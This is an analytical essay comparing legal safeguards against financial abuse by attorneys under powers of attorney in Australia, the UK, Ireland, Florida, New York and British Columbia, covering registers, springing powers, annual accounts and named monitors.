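Each Australian state and territory has its own law on enduring powers. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Enduring Powers of Attorney and Guardianship*, a discussion paper chapter, describes important differences in the test of capacity and in who may assess it. Tasmania requires every enduring power to be registered, while elsewhere registration is generally necessary only for dealings in land.

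This also causes trouble for honest attorneys. According to SMS Magazine's *EPOA system needs national rules* (2023), financial advisers complained that banks and other institutions verified powers so inconsistently that some attorneys with valid powers could not pay bills.

In 2017 the Commission recommended a national online register of enduring powers and of guardians and financial administrators appointed by courts and tribunals. It wanted the states to agree on common laws and a model document first. The attorneys-general of the federal, state and territory governments have since made several decisions without reaching the end:

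- In November 2019 they agreed to create a mandatory register, which the Australian Banking Association's *Mandatory national Power of Attorney register a win for older Australians* (2019) welcomed as "a big leap forward". The federal Office of Impact Analysis noted that ministers had made the agreement without a regulatory impact statement, the usual assessment of a rule's costs and benefits.
- They consulted on the design until June 2021. That November they acknowledged feedback that the underlying laws needed reform, and asked officials to consider other models for the register and to recommend ways of making state laws more consistent by the end of 2022.
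- The Attorney-General's Department's *National Register of Enduring Powers of Attorney* describes the scheme as under consideration and not yet established. No decision to build it appears to have followed by the end of 2026.

The Commission was probably right to put common laws across the states before a register. A bank in Perth could use a register to check that a Queensland power exists, but it would still need to know what Queensland law allows the attorney to do. But this order also means that one reluctant state can delay the register for everyone.

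### The case for and against registration

A register gives banks, relatives and investigators one authoritative copy of the power. In Scotland, a copy authenticated by the Public Guardian is sufficient evidence of the original's contents, so an altered document is easy to expose. On registration, the Public Guardian also sends a copy to the donor and to up to two other people if the donor has requested this in the document. A mother who appoints her son as attorney can therefore make sure that her daughter knows.

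The office that keeps the register is also an obvious place to report concerns about an attorney. An American county office that records a power of attorney for a house sale has no comparable duty to look into what the attorney does next.

Registration also provides a count of powers of attorney, but in Scotland, as in England, the count does not show how many are in use. Ireland's register could give a better indication, because it must mark the powers that attorneys have notified. Complaints per notified power would be much closer to a rate of abuse than anything England or Scotland publishes.

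The clearest drawback is delay. Scotland's average wait rose from 199 working days in January 2026 to 224 in June, compared with 45 in England in 2025/26. The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the Scottish OPG, blamed a 40 per cent rise in submissions over four years, to 101,826, and a 26-year-old computer system. It has added 14 permanent and 20 temporary staff. If the office finds a mistake after ten months, the donor may no longer have the capacity to sign again.

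The office can register an urgent power in about five working days, for example when the donor has lost capacity and somebody has to make decisions for her. It expedited 1,564 powers in September 2025, about one for every six it received in an average month that quarter. Families need this route, but it leaves less time for a warning to reach the office, as the psychiatrist's attempt in *Re A* suggests.

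A demanding process may also discourage people from making a power of attorney. Ireland registered 1,413 enduring powers in 2024, according to gov.ie's *Minister Foley and Minister of State Naughton welcome the 2024 annual report*, while Scotland received more than 95,000 submissions in 2024/25. Ireland also registered 705 court orders in 2024 appointing someone to make decisions for a person, about one for every two enduring powers. The Law Society of Ireland's *‘Over-engineered’ DSS portal falls short* blames an "overly complex and restrictive digital system" that is poorly suited to some older people. Solicitors have an interest in how people make powers, but Irish Legal News' *Review acknowledges solicitor concerns about registering EPAs* reported that an independent review acknowledged their concerns.

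The Irish system was less than two years old at the end of 2024, which must explain some of the gap with Scotland. By the time of the review the Irish total had passed 5,000, still very small compared with Scotland's. People who never make a power of attorney may need a court appointment later, or may give a relative their bank card and PIN without any registrar knowing.

Privacy is harder to weigh because a register can reveal who has lost capacity. Ireland's "notified" mark does this, and fraudsters could use the information, so there is a good reason to restrict searches. An entry for a Scottish guardianship reveals much the same thing, and the planned online register will be open to everyone. Open access will make it more useful to estranged relatives with genuine worries, but also to strangers looking for people who cannot check their own bank statements.

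Registration can also make people less careful. A bank clerk may treat a registered power as a sign that somebody has approved the attorney, even though in Scotland the registering office has mostly confirmed that the paperwork is complete.

### Whether registration reduces abuse

No well-known study shows that registration lowers the rate of abuse. Australian supporters of a national register have based their case mainly on how they expect it to work. Purser (2023), in *Strengthening the Response to Elder Financial Abuse*, called for reform based on evidence.

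Comparing complaints before and after a register opens would not show whether it reduces theft. A new office gives people somewhere to complain, so recorded cases could rise even while theft falls. Comparing Scotland with an American state would not be much better, because Scotland also requires an interview at signing, which might explain any difference.

Australia could run a much better test if it ever builds its register. The states and territories could join at different times, ideally in random order. Auditors could then examine the bank records of random samples of people who had lost capacity, in places that had joined and places that had not yet joined. They would need to count everything that relatives took, including money taken with bank cards or through joint accounts, because a thief who finds a power of attorney harder to use may switch methods. If losses fell further where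 registration had begun, the register would probably be the reason. With only eight states and territories, the test could detect only a fairly large effect.

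## Florida's ban on powers that start at incapacity

Few American donors have a register to protect them, but in many states they can delay the start of the attorney's authority. A springing power takes effect only when a stated event happens, usually the donor's loss of capacity. Until then, no bank should accept it. Florida based its law largely on the 2006 Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which allows springing powers, but stopped recognising most new ones in October 2011.

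### The case for waiting

A springing power, which starts only when the donor loses capacity, never gives anyone access to her savings if she stays capable until she dies. Craft (2015), in *Preventing Exploitation and Preserving Autonomy*, argues that powers should spring by default, mainly because so many people fill in a form without a lawyer. The 2006 Act's model form gives the attorney immediate authority unless the donor writes otherwise under "Special Instructions". Craft suspects that many donors don't know they can delay the power. They may also think "effective immediately" means only that the document is valid once signed, not that the attorney could use it at the bank the same day.

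Whitton (2007), in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship*, takes the opposite view, asking why a donor who trusts someone to handle her money when she can no longer check on him wouldn't trust him while she can. An immediate power lets her see how he manages and replace him if he does it badly. It also helps a donor who still has capacity but needs someone to do her banking, for example while she is in hospital with a broken hip. Whitton helped to draft the 2006 Act, and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gave much the same reason for making immediate authority the default.

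The trial run is an advantage, but the argument about trust holds only if agents remain as trustworthy as they were when the donor chose them. A son who was honest at the signing may have gambling debts ten years later. Whitton also concedes that most donors struggle to find even one trustworthy person.

How much a springing power protects the donor depends on her condition. While she is well, the attorney cannot act, but she could have spotted any theft herself by reading her statements. The delay probably protects her most during a slow decline, when she is still legally capable but has stopped opening her post, though that is also when she most needs someone to pay her bills. Once the power takes effect, the attorney has the same unsupervised access as any other attorney.

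Craft's own example shows this limit. A daughter downloads a form for her 82-year-old mother, moves in, loses money at a casino and takes $145,768. That figure is the average loss in a study of 79 cases of exploitation by relatives, friends, neighbours and caregivers. But the mother's mind was already declining when she signed, so a springing power would have delayed the daughter perhaps only until her mother saw a doctor.

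In the commissioners' survey of lawyers, 61 per cent said their clients preferred immediate powers, 23 per cent said springing ones, and 16 per cent saw no trend. Yet 89 per cent thought the law should allow springing powers. As Craft points out, nobody had asked the public directly, and clients may have followed their lawyers' advice.

### Proving that the donor has lost capacity

Springing powers are difficult because somebody has to decide when they start. Dementia usually comes on gradually, and Craft accepts that a person's capacity can vary with the day or even the hour. It also varies with the decision. A donor may know that she wants her care home paid but be unable to weigh up an offer for her house. A typical springing power gives the attorney all his authority at once, so the doctor has to declare the donor either capable or incapable, though her capacity is often partial or changeable.

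A doctor may well hesitate to sign the certificate, because it gives control of a patient's money to a relative the doctor may never have met, and another relative may dispute it. Doctors also change their minds, as the general practitioner did in the Scottish case *Re A*. A donor who doesn't think she is ill can refuse to see a doctor.

The attorney needs evidence from the donor's doctor to bring the power into force, but under medical privacy law he may have no right to that evidence until the power is in force. Even if he gets a letter from the doctor, the bank can't tell whether a finding of incapacity made in March is still true in June.

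Craft replies that powers for health care already depend on the same kind of finding. This is a fair point, but a hospital doctor can assess the patient in person before a particular treatment, while a bank clerk has only the letter.

### Section 109 of the Uniform Act

The 2006 Act deals with these problems mainly in section 109:

1. The donor can name one or more people to determine, in writing, that the event has happened. The official comment confirms that she can name the attorney.
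2. If she names nobody to judge her incapacity, or the person she named cannot or will not decide, a doctor can do it. States may also allow a licensed psychologist.
3. Anyone she named to judge her incapacity can obtain her medical information and talk to her doctors. The Act treats that person as her representative under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal law on medical privacy.

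A donor is incapacitated here if she cannot manage her property or business affairs because her ability to take in and evaluate information, or to make or communicate decisions, is impaired. She also counts as incapacitated if she is missing, detained or stuck outside the United States. In those cases, a lawyer, a judge or a suitable official decides whether she is incapacitated if nobody she named has done so.

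The Act also lets the bank rely on an attorney's certificate, made under penalty of perjury, that the event has happened.

These rules make a springing power easier to use, partly by weakening it as a safeguard. If the donor names her attorney to decide whether she is incapacitated, he can activate his own authority by stating in writing that she is. The doctor in step 2 cannot overrule him because, according to the comment, that fallback is not a way to challenge the decision of someone the donor chose. A relative who disagrees would have to go to court. The threat of a perjury charge may worry a careless attorney, but one who is willing to steal from the donor will probably sign a false certificate too.

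Naming somebody else is safer, and it avoids a gap in the privacy rule, which covers only people the donor named for this purpose. If she names nobody, her doctor can decide whether she is incapacitated, but section 109 does not entitle the attorney to see her records. States still use this model. The Utah Code's *When power of attorney is effective* (2024), for instance, has the same basic rule.

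### Florida's rule and its exceptions

Florida used to allow a power of attorney that took effect only when the donor lost capacity. The attorney activated it by delivering affidavits (sworn statements). The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2011) records that the House voted 115 to 0 on 4 May 2011 for the law that banned these powers. The law took effect on 1 October that year.

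An attorney can now use a Florida power as soon as the donor has signed it with the required formalities. Under the Florida Statutes' *When power of attorney is effective* (2025), a power is ineffective if it says that it will start on a future date or when a future event happens. On its face, this makes the whole power ineffective, not just the condition, so if a donor writes "only if I lose capacity" on a downloaded form, nobody can use the power.

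There are two express exceptions:

- A springing power from before October 2011 can still take effect. The doctor with primary responsibility for the donor's care must swear that she lacks the capacity to manage property. The doctor must hold a Florida licence, which could be awkward for a donor who has since moved to Georgia.
- A member of the armed forces can sign a power in advance that starts on deployment.

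The ban's effect on springing powers from other states is less certain. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2011) says that Florida accepts a power if the donor signed it as her own state required. But it says Florida law governs the effectiveness of any power used in Florida, and the ban's list of exceptions does not mention powers from other states. A donor who moves to Florida would be wise to sign a new power while she still has capacity.

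The official reasons for the 2011 law do not explain the ban very well. The Senate's analysts said the bill would bring Florida closer to the Uniform Act and make state laws more consistent, but its ban on springing powers did the opposite. Analysts in both the Senate and the House described the ban without arguing for it.

Florida most likely banned these powers because a doctor's affidavit takes time to get and gives a bank one more thing to question. The committee that proposed the new law included lawyers for the Florida Bankers Association and for title insurers, who insure the ownership of land, as well as lawyers who advise families. All of them had reason to want a document that could be used as soon as it was presented.

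The ban lets a dishonest attorney start stealing on the day the donor signs. But if anyone asks a Florida court to find that the donor lacks capacity, the attorney's authority over her property is suspended until the case ends or the court restores some of that authority. A relative can therefore freeze the attorney's access by filing a petition, whether out of worry or spite, although the attorney can ask the court for emergency permission to act.

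Nobody seems to have measured whether the ban changed the amount of abuse in Florida. A study would need to compare losses in Florida and similar states before and after 2011, and without a register, even finding the powers of attorney would be hard.

### Keeping an immediate power out of reach

A donor who wants to delay the use of an immediate power can leave the signed document with a lawyer, which Americans call holding it in escrow. She tells the lawyer to release it to the attorney when she asks or when she can no longer manage her affairs. In Florida these instructions should go in a separate letter, because a condition in the power itself could make it ineffective.

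The lawyer now has to judge the donor's capacity, and will need her written permission to speak to her doctor. Someone else should know where the document is, in case the lawyer retires or dies. Whitton warns that a donor who never tells the attorney about the power may find him unavailable or unwilling when she needs him. Craft thinks donors hide immediate powers because they fear them, and would talk more openly about springing ones.

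Copies are another weakness of escrow. Bennett's *The Applicability of Foreign Powers of Attorney to Real Property Transactions* notes that an attorney in Florida generally needs only a photocopy or digital copy, though a land office may require the original. Keeping the original in a lawyer's safe therefore does little to stop an attorney who left the signing with a photograph of it. Elder Needs Law's *Florida Power of Attorney Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that the power can rule out copies, so a donor who uses escrow should probably include that restriction.

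In England, the donor of a lasting power over property chooses on the form whether her attorney can use it as soon as it is registered or only when she lacks capacity. The second option is a kind of springing power, and the form includes a warning that the attorney may have to prove her incapacity each time he uses it. Registration doesn't help him prove it, because the English register has no equivalent of Ireland's second notification, which records that the donor has lost capacity.

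### One care bill under each arrangement

Suppose Joan has dementia that varies from day to day. Her care home charges $6,000 a month, and she has missed two payments. On a good morning she can explain what she owes, but by evening she insists she has paid. The home will ask her to leave unless it receives the $12,000 within thirty days. Joan's power of attorney names her daughter Ruth, who is honest.

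- Under a springing power that needs a doctor's certificate, the doctor may see Joan on a good morning and refuse to sign. Joan could write a cheque that day with Ruth's help, but Ruth cannot count on another good morning next month.
- If the springing power names Ruth as the judge of her mother's incapacity, she can write the statement and pay that afternoon. A dishonest daughter could do so just as fast.
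- Under an immediate power in Florida, Ruth simply pays. She could also have emptied the account at any time since the signing.
- If a lawyer is holding an immediate power, Joan can ask for its release on a good morning, and nobody has to find that she lacks capacity. If she won't ask, the lawyer has to decide.
- In England, Ruth can pay at once if the power is registered and Joan chose immediate use. If Joan chose the other option, Ruth can act only when Joan cannot make this decision, and the bank may want a doctor's letter.

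If the power takes effect too late, Joan could lose her room. The delay may also lead Ruth to apply for guardianship, which could easily cost more than the interest on the debt, or to use her mother's bank card and PIN, which gives Joan none of the protection of a formal power.

A power that takes effect too early is more dangerous if the attorney is dishonest. Suppose Joan has appointed her son Martin instead, and the doctor sees her while an infection is making her much more confused than usual. Two weeks later she has recovered, but Martin controls her savings and house, and section 109 does not require anyone to examine her again. She may be able to revoke the power. But if she tells the bank that money is missing, Martin can produce the doctor's letter saying she doesn't understand her finances.

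Joan could reduce both risks by signing two powers. One would take effect immediately and cover a single account holding $18,000, enough for three months of care fees. The other would cover everything else, and she could make it springing or, in Florida, leave it with a lawyer. Under both the Uniform Act and Florida's law, signing the second does not cancel the first unless she says so. Ruth could then pay the care home on any day. If Martin were the agent instead, he could use the first power to steal the $18,000 but not the house.

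## Accounts: English attorneys, English deputies and Irish attorneys

Limits on when an attorney's authority begins no longer protect the donor once he is using her money. If she has lost capacity, someone else has to check his spending. An English attorney must keep accounts but usually shows them to no one, whereas an English deputy reports every year. Irish attorneys now face accounting requirements nearly as demanding as those for English deputies.

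### English attorneys

The Court of Protection can order any attorney under a lasting power to produce accounts. Under the *Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations* (2007), the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) can demand information and documents only if circumstances suggest that the attorney has exceeded his authority or acted against the donor's best interests, plans to do either, or has disobeyed the court. For a registered enduring power, the circumstances must suggest that the attorney is unsuitable. The regulations give the OPG no similar right over an unregistered enduring power.

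The OPG can ask a deputy for the same material after any complaint, or whenever it has another good reason. A sister's vague worry may therefore be enough for the OPG to ask for a deputy's accounts. If she is worried about an attorney, she may have to point to something suspicious, and the best evidence is usually in the accounts, which she cannot see.

Some attorneys have to submit accounts for a while after an investigation. About 5 per cent of the 2,982 investigations that the Office of the Public Guardian closed in 2025/26 ended in an alternative to court action, such as asking attorneys to send a revised account a few months later to show that they are now following the code of practice. At most about 150 cases ended with a request for a revised account.

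### English deputies

A deputy has to report because the court orders it. The OPG can specify what the report contains, including accounts in a set form, and can require the deputy to verify the figures. The deputy can ask for more time if he gives a reason.

There were 64,456 deputyships at the end of March 2026, 5.6 per cent more than a year earlier. During 2025/26 the Office of the Public Guardian obtained reports an average of 31 working days after the reporting period ended, within its target of 40. It then took 22 working days to review them, against a target of 15. The Office blamed the delay on staffing and a growing caseload, and said it had given priority to new lay deputies and the most vulnerable people.

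Those averages add up to 53 working days, or nearly eleven weeks. If a deputy steals in the first week of his reporting year, more than fourteen months may pass before a reviewer sees the figures.

The OPG also commissions visits to donors and attorneys, and to deputies and the people they act for. A visitor may notice something the accounts can't show, such as that a woman with £80,000 in the bank has no warm coat. The OPG commissioned 10,647 of these visits in 2025/26, 14 per cent fewer than the year before.

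A deputy usually also gives a security bond, which an insurer or bank must back and the court can enforce. Unless the court ends it sooner, the bond lasts for two years after the death of the person the deputy acted for, or seven years after the deputy leaves the role for another reason.

The OPG cannot investigate an attorney once the donor has died, but it can still require a final report from a deputy after the death of the person he acted for. If the deputy has died too, his personal representatives must supply it. If the OPG is dissatisfied with the report, it can ask the court to enforce the bond. The bond helps only if somebody spots the loss in time.

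### Irish attorneys

An Irish attorney cannot normally use the power until the Director of the Decision Support Service accepts his notice that the donor lacks capacity for a decision it covers, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Powers of attorney* explains. Section 75 of the 2015 Act, in the current text published by Revised Acts, then gives an attorney with authority over property these duties:

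1. Within three months of the Director accepting the notice, he must file a schedule of the donor's assets and debts, with a projection of her income and spending.
2. From the date of acceptance, he must keep proper accounts and financial records. The Director or an official visitor can inspect them at any reasonable time.
3. Within twelve months of the acceptance, and at least every twelve months after that, he must file a written report with the accounts. It must list all costs, expenses and pay that he has claimed or received.

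The attorney's first report covers the period from the day he gave notice, not the later day when the Director accepted it. Each later report starts from the date of the last one, so he cannot leave out any period. While he waits for the Director's decision, he can pay to maintain the donor, prevent losses and make decisions that cannot reasonably wait, but he must report these acts too, according to Revised Acts.

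Under the 2015 Act as first passed, the three months ran from registration. An amending Act of 2022 moved the starting point to the accepted notice. The amendments to section 75 took effect on 26 April 2023, the day the new system opened, so apparently no attorney had to follow the original timetable.

If a report is late or incomplete, the Director must tell the attorney and set a new deadline. If the attorney misses that deadline too, the Director can accept an incomplete report that is substantially in order, give further directions, or decide that the attorney may no longer act. Before removing an attorney, the Director must consult them and, where appropriate, the donor. The 2022 Act added a duty to give reasons and a right for the attorney or donor to appeal to the court within 21 days.

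In England only the court can remove an attorney who refuses to account, so the Irish procedure should be quicker. But section 75 does not require a bond, and removing an attorney does not recover anything he has stolen.

This system does not cover older powers. *Enduring powers of attorney*, a guide by the law firm Lavelle Partners, explains that powers made before 26 April 2023 still come under the Powers of Attorney Act 1996. One parent's attorney might therefore report every year while the other's does not, depending on when each parent signed.

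It is too early to say how well attorneys are complying. According to the government's summary of 2024 on gov.ie, the service supervised 1,047 "decision supporters" that year. This term covers attorneys, court-appointed representatives and others, and the summary does not separate them or give the number who filed late. Many donors whose powers went on the register in 2024 presumably still have capacity, so their attorneys owe no reports yet.

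### American attorneys

The American rule is closer to the English one for attorneys. Under section 114 of the 2006 Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an attorney must keep records unless the power says otherwise, but does not have to file them with anyone. Only the donor, the courts, guardians, other fiduciaries, protective agencies and estate representatives can require the attorney to disclose them. The donor can use the document to give others the same right, such as a monitor.

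A daughter who suspects her brother is not on that list. She can ask a court to review his conduct under section 116, which also lets in some people who may know more than she does:

- a guardian or other fiduciary, and the person who makes the donor's health-care decisions;
- anyone due to receive property or a benefit when the donor dies, and certain beneficiaries of her trusts;
- an agency responsible for protecting her;
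- a bank or other business that somebody has asked to accept the power.

The donor's close relatives, her caregiver and others concerned for her welfare can also petition. The attorney can too, which could help an honest son who wants a judge to look at his accounts before his sister accuses him of wrongdoing.

The daughter's cheaper option is to report her suspicion to the local adult protective services agency, which can request the records itself. An Irish daughter has a similar choice. In *DSS Director clarifies position with new EPAs*, Flynn (2024), the Director of the Decision Support Service (DSS), notes that complaints under the 1996 Act could go only to court, but anyone can now complain to the service about an attorney on specified grounds.

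### A worked account

Suppose a son has managed his mother's money for a year and produces these figures:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Opening balance | £60,000 |
| Income | £18,000 |
| Documented spending | £33,000 |
| Expected closing balance | £45,000 |
| Actual closing balance | £27,000 |
| Unexplained | £18,000 |

The expected balance is the opening balance plus income, less documented spending. The bank holds £18,000 less than that.

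This does not prove theft. The son may have paid a cleaner in cash, lost the roofer's invoice, or moved money to a savings account and forgotten to list it. Bank statements should narrow the possibilities. If they show £1,500 going to his own account every month, those transfers make up the whole £18,000, and he has to explain what they were for.

An attorney who takes the donor's money may call it wages for looking after her. In England, an attorney has no right to pay unless the power of attorney expressly provides for it, while a deputy needs a direction from the court, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026). In a 2014 case cited in the report, Denzil Lush held that an attorney had exceeded his authority by awarding himself a salary, because the relevant section of the form was blank.

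Who would notice the missing £18,000 depends on the son's legal position:

| The son is | Who would normally see the account | When |
|---|---|---|
| An English attorney | Nobody | Only if the OPG or the court asks for it |
| An English deputy | An OPG reviewer | About eleven weeks after the reporting year, on average |
| An Irish attorney | The Decision Support Service | After he files his annual report |
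| An American attorney under the 2006 Act | Nobody | Only if someone entitled to the records asks, or a court orders disclosure |

### How a thief can make the account balance

The example is kind to the reviewer, because the son has left an obvious hole. With a little more effort he could have hidden it:

- **Inflated invoices.** Suppose his £33,000 of spending includes £2,000 for a bathroom repair. A friendly builder bills £20,000 instead and hands back £18,000. Documented spending rises to £51,000, and the account balances to the pound.
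- **An undisclosed account.** His mother has another £40,000 in a savings account that he never lists. It is missing from both the opening and the closing balance, so he can empty it without changing a figure in the table.
- **Missing income.** She receives £21,000, including £3,000 in cash from a lodger. He reports £18,000 and keeps the rest.
- **A cheap sale.** He buys her £300,000 house for £200,000 and pays the full price into her account. The receipts agree with the contract, and only a valuation would reveal the loss.

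A neglectful attorney can also produce perfect accounts. For example, if he refuses to buy his mother new hearing aids, her closing balance will be higher.

To catch these things, a reviewer needs information from somebody other than the attorney, such as the bank, the pension provider or a valuer. The Irish projection of spending may also help, since a £20,000 bathroom would look odd if the son had budgeted £2,000 for repairs. The opening schedule is less reliable because he writes it himself. If he had been using his mother's bank card for two years before he gave notice of her incapacity, the first balance would not include the money he took.

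### What it would take to review every attorney

The English register holds more than ten million powers of attorney, about 165 for every deputyship. The OPG already misses its review target with deputies alone, so it could not cope if every attorney had to file accounts.

That comparison overstates the work, because an English version of the Irish rule would require reports only from attorneys managing money for donors without capacity. Their number is unknown, but if they held one in ten registered powers, they would submit about 1.06 million accounts a year, more than sixteen times the number of deputyships.

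The OPG's 22 working days include the time a report spends waiting, so we cannot use them to work out how long it takes to read one. If reading a report takes two hours and a reviewer works 1,500 hours a year, 1.06 million accounts would need about 1,400 full-time reviewers. On the same assumptions, deputies' reports need about 86. In 2017 Lush put the cost of a deputy's protections at £320 a year. At that rate, the bill for 1.06 million accounts would be about £340 million a year.

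Random selection would be much cheaper. If the OPG reviewed 5 per cent of those accounts each year, it would read about 53,000, somewhat fewer than it expects from deputies. An attorney who served for ten years would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one review and could not predict the year. With a 1 per cent sample, the chance would be just under 10 per cent, which probably would not deter a determined thief.

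Either sample would probably need a change in the law. Under the 2007 regulations, the OPG can demand an attorney's papers only when circumstances suggest that something is wrong, and random selection is not evidence of a problem. The same difficulty applies to the lawyer Ann Stanyer's proposal for random checks on powers in use.

### Late accounts and honest ones

The Office of the Public Guardian calls the prompt arrival of deputies' reports a strong indicator that they are complying with its wider standards. This seems too generous, because prompt reports are a good sign that deputies are organised, but a deputy who is stealing has every reason to file on time. An average of 31 days is also little guide to the few who never file, who are the most worrying.

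Attorneys who fail to supply financial information are not always stealing. In one case the OPG describes, a care home served an eviction notice on a donor whose attorneys had not paid her fees or supplied such information. Investigators went through her accounts and found no mismanagement. The attorneys had been unable to decide whether to sell her house or let the fees build up as a debt against it. With help from the OPG and the local authority, they chose the debt, and she stayed in the home. If the OPG had treated the missing paperwork as proof of dishonesty, she might have lost attorneys who only needed advice.

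Annual reports probably discourage casual borrowing by a relative who expects to explain every transfer. It is much less certain that they deter planned theft, since someone willing to steal £18,000 may also be willing to fake an invoice. The OPG's headline figures measure how quickly reports arrive and how quickly staff review them. A count of the thefts that reviewers found before anyone complained would be more useful, although it would still omit the thefts that reporting had prevented.

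The evidence from Ireland is no better yet. An independent review found the Director's role effective and the service's legal functions working well, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report*. These findings are encouraging about how the office runs, but they do not measure theft. A wider review of the Act is due by April 2028, when many more attorneys should have filed at least one annual report.

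### Who pays for the review

In England, the person under a deputyship pays for the supervision. The deputy pays an assessment fee from her funds at the start, then an annual fee that depends on how closely the OPG supervises him. The OPG reduces or waives the fees for people who qualify. At the end of 2025/26 it was still owed £2.7 million, down from £3.1 million a year earlier.

An American relative who petitions a court usually has to pay a lawyer before seeing the records. Annual supervision spares relatives that financial risk, but everyone is charged for it, including people whose attorneys are honest.

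A flat charge of £320 a year would also weigh more heavily on poorer donors. A donor with £600,000 would hardly notice it, but it would take 4 per cent of the savings of a donor with £8,000, quite possibly more than the interest she earns on them. If England ever required attorneys to report, it could exempt small estates, but the exemption would then remove this check for the donors who can least afford to lose £3,000 to a son.

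## Named monitors in British Columbia and New York

A donor who does not want to rely on a public office can ask someone she knows to monitor her attorney. Depending on where she lives, she may be able to name a monitor with a right to see the attorney's records, choose people who must be told about the power before it is registered, or appoint a second attorney. How much each arrangement protects her depends partly on whether the person knows about the role, can see the records, has time to read them, is independent of the attorney, and can stop a payment.

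### British Columbia's compulsory monitor

In British Columbia, a representation agreement serves some of the same purposes as a durable power of attorney. In the *Representation Agreement Act* (1996), the donor is the "adult" and the attorney is the "representative". The donor can let the attorney handle routine financial tasks, such as paying her bills, collecting her pension, buying food and making investments. Agreements made since September 2011 cannot give the attorney wider authority over her property.

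A donor can make one of these agreements even if she is incapable of making a contract or managing her routine finances. Factors in the test include whether she communicates a wish for help, can show approval or disapproval of people, and trusts the attorney. Many of these donors could not have checked an attorney's accounts even when they signed, which is probably why the Act usually requires a monitor.

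A donor whose agreement covers her finances must name a monitor unless:

- her attorney is her spouse, a trust company, a credit union, or the Public Guardian and Trustee, a public official who can investigate attorneys and also act as one; or
- she has given the financial authority to two or more attorneys who must act unanimously.

If a person needs a monitor and does not name one, the attorney gets no valid authority over her money. Families without a lawyer are unlikely to miss this requirement if they use Nidus Personal Planning Resource Centre's *Representation Agreement (Section 7)* (2023), a standard form for naming one attorney and a monitor.

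The exemption for spouses covers anyone living with the donor in a marriage-like relationship, with no minimum period, so a partner who moved in recently could take charge of the donor's pension without a monitor.

The monitor's job works like this:

1. The monitor completes a certificate when the donor makes the agreement, and so knows about the role.
2. The monitor must make reasonable efforts to find out whether the attorney is doing his duty. This includes a right to see his accounts on request, without any grounds for suspicion, and to visit and speak with the donor at any reasonable time.
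3. A monitor who has reason to believe that the attorney is breaking his duties can also make him report on particular matters. The monitor must tell the donor and all the attorneys the reason for this belief.
4. If the monitor still has reason to believe it after that, the monitor must promptly inform the Public Guardian and Trustee, who can investigate and ask a court to cancel the agreement.

The monitor's right to visit makes it harder to isolate the donor. A son who tells callers that his mother is too tired to see anyone must still let the monitor in.

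The monitor cannot block a payment, however, and the Act gives the monitor no express right to get records from the bank. If the attorney leaves a savings account out of his records, the monitor may never learn of it.

If the monitor dies, resigns or loses capacity, the attorney's authority stops until the Public Guardian and Trustee or the court appoints a replacement, or the court decides that none is necessary. This prevents monitoring from lapsing unnoticed, but it may also leave an honest daughter unable to pay her mother's care home because the monitor, her mother's 86-year-old friend, has died. Donors who name a monitor voluntarily can avoid this by stating in the agreement that the attorney may continue to act.

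### New York's optional monitor

The New York State Law Revision Commission's *Recommendation on Proposed Revisions to the General Obligations Law Powers of Attorney* (2007) proposed a monitor for New York, based on similar provisions in Wisconsin and Minnesota. The Commission thought requiring formal accounts from every attorney would make powers of attorney harder to use, but it wanted someone to be able to review an attorney's conduct without the cost of going to court. It compared the monitor to a trust protector, whom the creator of a trust can appoint to make sure the trustees respect the creator's wishes.

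The New York State Senate's *Statutory short form power of attorney* (2021) lets the donor name a monitor by initialing a box and writing in the monitor's name and address. The monitor can then ask the attorney for a copy of the power and a record of every transaction. The New York State Senate's *Standard of care; fiduciary duties; compelling disclosure of record* (2021) requires the attorney to provide them within fifteen days of a written request.

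The monitor can also get records from banks and others who hold them, according to the New York State Senate's *Appointment of monitor* (2014). This is an advantage over British Columbia because the monitor need not rely on what the attorney produces. The monitor still has to know which banks to ask, so a donor should give her monitor a list of her accounts.

The New York State Law Revision Commission describes a case in which an attorney tried to reconstruct more than three years of undocumented cash transactions. He said that he had paid the donor's rent and utilities in cash, but her cheque registers indicated that she had paid the same bills by cheque. He had to reimburse her estate $163,000 plus interest. A monitor who compared his records with the bank's could have asked about the cash in the first few months.

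The New York monitor is weaker in other ways. The donor, the witnesses and the attorney all sign the form, but the monitor doesn't, so a donor can name her niece as monitor without telling her. The law on monitors gives them no right to visit the donor and imposes no fiduciary duty on them, and a monitor can ignore the attorney for years without breaking that law.

If the attorney refuses to hand over the records, the New York State Senate's *Special proceedings* (2021) allows the monitor to ask a court to order him to produce them. The monitor can also ask the court to decide whether the power of attorney is valid, or to remove an attorney who has broken his duties or is unfit. If the court removes him, it can then order him to hand over the donor's property.

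This takes time, and the section does not provide for the monitor's legal costs. In a Brooklyn case with a 2024 case number, the people who owed an account had still not produced one in April 2026 (New York Courts, 2026). The person demanding it may not have been a monitor, but a monitor would have to use the same procedure.

The donor's children can bring some of these proceedings without being monitors. In *Matter of Sawkins*, a woman's siblings sought an account of her time as attorney after the donor had died, and a New York appeal court upheld the order that she provide one. A monitor mainly gains the right to see records while the donor is alive and before anyone has grounds for a lawsuit.

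### England's people to notify

An English donor can list "people to notify" in her lasting power of attorney. The applicant sends each of them a form before applying to register it, as the official guide *Make, register or end a lasting power of attorney* explains. They have three weeks to object, according to MyLawyer's *Lasting power of attorney*, but the applicant can apply without waiting for their replies. The people notified have no right to see the attorney's records afterwards.

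Someone who wants to object because they suspect fraud or pressure must send separate forms to the Court of Protection and the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG), according to the OPG's *LP3 People to notify*. An objection to one attorney may not prevent registration if the donor has appointed others.

The people notified can catch a problem with the signing, such as a donor who no longer understood the document, but the notice usually comes too early for them to have evidence of theft. Some solicitors told the Ministry of Justice that notification could help a donor who puts off registration. The notice then arrives closer to when the attorney takes over, and its recipients may know more about the attorney's behaviour.

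### Two attorneys

A second attorney can provide more protection than a monitor, but only if the two must act together. Suppose Joan appoints her honest daughter Ruth and her dishonest son Martin. If they may act separately, Martin can transfer $50,000 on his own signature, even if Ruth objects. In New York, she can demand that he produce his records within fifteen days, but the money may be gone by then.

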